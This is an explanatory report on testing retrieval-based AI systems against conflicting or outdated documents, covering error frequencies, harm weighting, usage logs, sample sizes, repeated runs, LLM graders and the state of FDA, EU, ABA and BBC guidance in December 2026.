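The table combines GPT-4o's error rates in HealthContradict with two invented sets of frequencies for 10,000 questions.

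| Evidence | GPT-4o wrong (%) | Questions, good collection | Wrong answers | Questions, poor collection | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct page | 2.5 | 9,500 | 237.5 | 7,500 | 187.5 |
| Both, wrong first | 18.9 | 400 | 75.6 | 2,000 | 378.0 |
| Wrong page | 35.5 | 100 | 35.5 | 500 | 177.5 |
| Total | | 10,000 | about 349 | 10,000 | 743 |

The same model gives about 349 wrong answers with the good collection and 743 with the poor one. With the good collection, 5% of questions have conflicting or misleading evidence, and they account for about a third of the errors. With the poor collection, a quarter of questions have such evidence, and they account for three-quarters of the errors.

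Retrieval is still worthwhile with either collection, because GPT-4o would make 2,250 errors closed-book.

The best errors to work on first also depend on the frequencies. With the good collection, halving the error rate on correct pages would prevent about 119 errors, and halving it in the other two conditions would prevent about 56. With the poor collection, the figures are about 94 and 278, so work on conflicts would prevent far more errors.

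The example assumes that the wrong page always comes first when both are present. GPT-4o was wrong on only 5.5% of questions when the correct page came first, which would lower the first total from 349 to about 295. The example also leaves out searches that find nothing. If GPT-4o answered from memory in those cases, each percentage point of questions for which the search found no page instead of the correct one would add 20 errors. GPT-4o is an old model and these were yes-or-no questions, so a hospital should use the method with its own error rates.

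### Weighting errors by harm

To calculate a harm-weighted error, experts weight each wrong answer by the damage it could do if someone acted on it, and testers add up the weights. A simple count of errors would treat a wrong clinic phone number the same as a wrong dose.

Suppose a minor error counts as 1 and a serious one as 10, and that 5% of errors are serious when the system has a correct page, 20% when it has both pages, and 40% when it has only the wrong page. These numbers are invented, although the 40% is close to the 38% of reviews in MedMisBench that found a risk of serious harm. With the good collection, the weighted total is about 719. The 5% of questions with conflicting or misleading evidence account for 52% of that total, compared with 32% of errors when all errors count equally.

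The experts should agree on the weights before they see any results, since it's easy to choose weights that favour a preferred product. The report should also give the unweighted counts, because two groups of doctors might reasonably disagree about whether a serious error is ten or a hundred times as bad as a minor one. Unnecessary refusals can deserve a weight too, especially if they delay treatment or make a lawyer miss a deadline.

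### Why the frequencies have to come from logs

Researchers usually choose their questions because the sources conflict, so their studies can't show how often conflicts occur at a particular hospital. Two hospitals with the same model may also have very different numbers of outdated documents, and their staff may ask about different diseases.

The organisation therefore needs logs of real use. These should record the question and answer, whether the system searched, which passages reached the model and in what order, each passage's date or version, and which version of the model and its instructions was running. The question and answer alone aren't enough, because the same wrong answer could come from a misleading document or from a good one that the model ignored.

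Reviewers can then take a random sample of questions, find the correct answers, and assign each question to a condition. If 20 of 2,000 sampled questions had only misleading evidence, the estimated frequency would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6% to 1.5%.

Software could search the logs for contradictions more cheaply, but it would miss some of them, as Zahweh and colleagues' detector did. It also can't find a conflict when all the retrieved documents repeat the same outdated advice. Reviewers should therefore check some of the questions the software doesn't flag, and compare the documents with a current authority as well as with each other.

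A new system has no logs yet. One way to get them is shadow deployment, in which the system answers real questions but staff don't see the answers. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the discussion paper, lists this as one way to confirm that a device works in practice. A few weeks of shadow deployment would give the hospital its first frequencies before the answers could harm a patient. The hospital would have to keep measuring them afterwards, because a new guideline or a disputed drug can quickly change what people ask and what the search returns.

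### How many questions are enough?

A perfect test result doesn't mean that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A system that passes all 300 tests could still fail on about 1% of such questions, or 100 in every 10,000. The testers could rule out only failure rates above 0.99% with 95% confidence. A single failure raises that limit to about 1.6%.

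A small test that finds no failures cannot rule out a high failure rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formula to exams in which candidates may use AI. Five tests without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 45%, and ten with a rate of up to 26%. It takes 29 tests without an event to bring the limit below 10%. A doctor who tries a new tool on ten questions and finds no mistakes can therefore conclude only that it probably fails less than about a quarter of the time.

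The limit applies separately to each run. If a hospital splits 300 questions evenly among six kinds of evidence, each run has only 50 questions. Even if the system makes no errors in the run with wrong evidence, its true error rate there could still be as high as 5.8%. This is one reason to use every question in every run. A random sample of 300 real questions would also test too few of the rare cases. If 1% of questions have only misleading evidence, the sample would contain about three of them.

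It is also easy to write test questions that are not independent. If 300 questions cover the same ten guidelines, a system that misreads one guideline may fail thirty questions at once. Asking one question 300 times would show how stable the system's answer is, but almost nothing about how it answers other questions.

To estimate the overall error rate precisely, the hospital needs the most test questions for the most common conditions. In the good collection, if the estimated error rate with correct pages is off by one percentage point, the estimated total changes by 95 errors per 10,000, while the same inaccuracy for wrong pages changes it by only one. But if errors caused by wrong pages could kill someone, the hospital will want to know their rate much more precisely than the overall estimate requires.

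### Asking the same question again

A chatbot may answer correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday, so a single run can miss a problem. Kelly and colleagues had each of 18 models answer every question six times. They used the six answers to calculate the chance that four of them, picked at random, would all be right:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here c is the number of right answers, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If a model is right five times out of six, its ordinary accuracy is 83%, but this score is only 5/15, or 33%. The score is lower because four answers picked from the six are all right only if the wrong answer is one of the two left out, and the chance of that is one in three.

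Kelly and colleagues also wrote four versions of each question with small changes, such as different names or a different order of clauses. To get full credit for a group, a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% by the stricter standard.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 answers in a group would be right 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster in certain groups of questions. A hospital can repeat the test to find the topics on which the system is unreliable, then restrict its use on those topics.

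The drop probably won't be the same size in medicine or law. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, more than half of the questions include an image, and the models could not use search. Repeated runs are still just as useful when a model can search, because the retrieved pages can also change.

Repeating the closed-book run also helps to interpret the flip rate, because some correct answers will become wrong the second time even without an added document. If this happens to 3% of them, a flip rate of 5% with wrong evidence is barely above chance variation, while a rate of 30% is clearly above it.

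Cost limits how much a team can repeat. Putting 300 questions through all seven runs once produces 2,100 answers, and doing so four times would produce 8,400. Repeating only 50 of the questions four times, and asking the rest once, keeps the total at 3,150. Those 50 should include the questions where an error would be most dangerous.

### Who marks the answers

Experts take a long time to mark thousands of free-text answers, so many teams use another language model to do it. However, that model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the answer key.

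Sun and colleagues tested this with 50 answers that GPT-4o and people both graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two human graders had a kappa of 0.90 with each other, while GPT-4o averaged 0.79 with them. If graders would agree half the time by chance, these values correspond to agreement on 95% and about 90% of answers. The sample is small, but several disagreements arose because GPT-4o leaned towards its prior knowledge.

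In one example, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home without a dentist. The passage falsely recommended sanding the decayed tooth and applying motor oil. The answer key was "yes", and the tested model repeated the passage's advice that home treatment works. GPT-4o, the grader, marked the answer wrong because the methods were dangerous. A doctor would also object to them, but the grader was only supposed to compare the answer with the key. A test plan can avoid this confusion by asking for two marks, one for whether the answer matches the key and one for whether it would be safe to follow.

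Sun and colleagues warn that stronger models may be even more biased as graders, because GPT-5.2 had particular trouble separating memory from context in their other experiments, though they didn't test it as a grader. The risk is probably greatest in the superseded-evidence run. A grader trained on last year's guideline could mark a correct new answer as wrong and an outdated one as right, which would make a system that fails to use new evidence look better than one that uses it.

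Even a small bias in the grader matters when most answers are right. Suppose a system is wrong 2.5% of the time, and the grader catches every error but also rejects 3% of the correct answers. The measured error rate would be 5.4%, more than double the real one.

Experts should therefore mark a random sample from every run without seeing the model's grades, and the team should report the agreement for each run. The sample needs to include answers the grader passed. Kelly and colleagues had every answer their grader failed reviewed by a model from a different company, which judged only 3% of them possibly right. That check shows the grader was rarely too strict, but not whether it was too lenient. Innolitics reports that the FDA's discussion paper proposes that graders be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model.

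### Pass marks and retesting

A team that sets its pass mark after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one the system already meets. Hall Render reports that the FDA is considering asking manufacturers to decide the scope of testing, the scoring rules, the expert graders and the pass marks in advance. A hospital could set separate limits, for instance on serious errors when the system is given wrong evidence and on refusals when it is given correct evidence, so that a good average can't hide a dangerous result. Innolitics reports that for questions without a single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice.

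A test result applies to one version of the system, so the team should test again when the model, its instructions, the search software or the document collection changes. Vendors can change a model without telling their customers, so Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024 that makers repeat a performance test every night. A few dozen carefully chosen questions would be enough to show that something had changed, but not to estimate a new error rate.

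Testers should compare the old and new versions of a system question by question. An update that fixes 20 answers and breaks 20 others leaves overall accuracy unchanged, even though the answers that became wrong may be about drug doses.

Changes to the documents also make parts of the old test wrong. When a new guideline replaces an old one, the team moves the old guideline from the correct-evidence run to the superseded-evidence run and updates the answer key. If the team keeps the old version, each update provides a realistic new test of whether the system can stop relying on outdated advice.

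### What the rules required in December 2026

No regulation or professional guidance in medicine, law or news appears to require this kind of conflict testing. Several documents call for parts of it, but the one that comes closest is not legally binding.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains which programs for health professionals count as medical devices. A program can avoid that status only if, among other things, a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. To support this review, the FDA recommends that developers identify guidelines by date or version, summarise how they validated the software, and point out missing or unexpected patient data. It also advises them to keep reference information up to date and show where it comes from.

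These recommendations would help a doctor notice an old guideline. But they mostly concern the information given to the doctor in the software and its labelling, so a developer could follow them without testing the program on two guidelines that disagree. The guidance isn't binding. Its exemption excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

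The August discussion paper goes further. According to Innolitics, it treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, and it proposes testing devices with repeated runs, reworded questions and reordered inputs. That would cover much of the plan above. But the FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for manufacturers. Comments were due by 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies submitted hundreds.

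The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. It also requires automatic logs, human oversight, and resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. These "inconsistencies" could include contradictory documents, but the Act doesn't explicitly require testing for them.

The high-risk category includes many AI medical devices, and AI systems that help courts research and interpret the law. It doesn't generally include a law firm's own research tool or a newsroom's chatbot. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to begin in August 2026 for systems such as those used by courts, and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable,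 the duties for medical devices didn't yet apply in December 2026.

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, says that how much checking an AI answer needs depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who tests a tool on a small set of contracts and finds the summaries accurate doesn't have to review every remaining contract by hand. This gives firms a good reason to test. But a tool could summarise contracts perfectly and still apply a repealed statute, and the opinion doesn't call for testing for that.

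The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) for technology companies, newsrooms and researchers. It includes a detailed list of ways AI assistants can fail and suggests using the list to design evaluations. It also calls for accurate, up-to-date facts, suitable sources and an honest indication of certainty. The guide is voluntary and doesn't set out an experiment with conflicting documents.

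Two of its examples show the errors such an experiment would catch. In May 2025 ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited named his successor, Leo XIV. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a 2023 news story that was out of date. ChatGPT's mistake would count as a failure in the correct-evidence run, and Copilot's in the superseded-evidence run. A newsroom that recorded both only as "outdated answers" might replace its old articles and still get errors like ChatGPT's.
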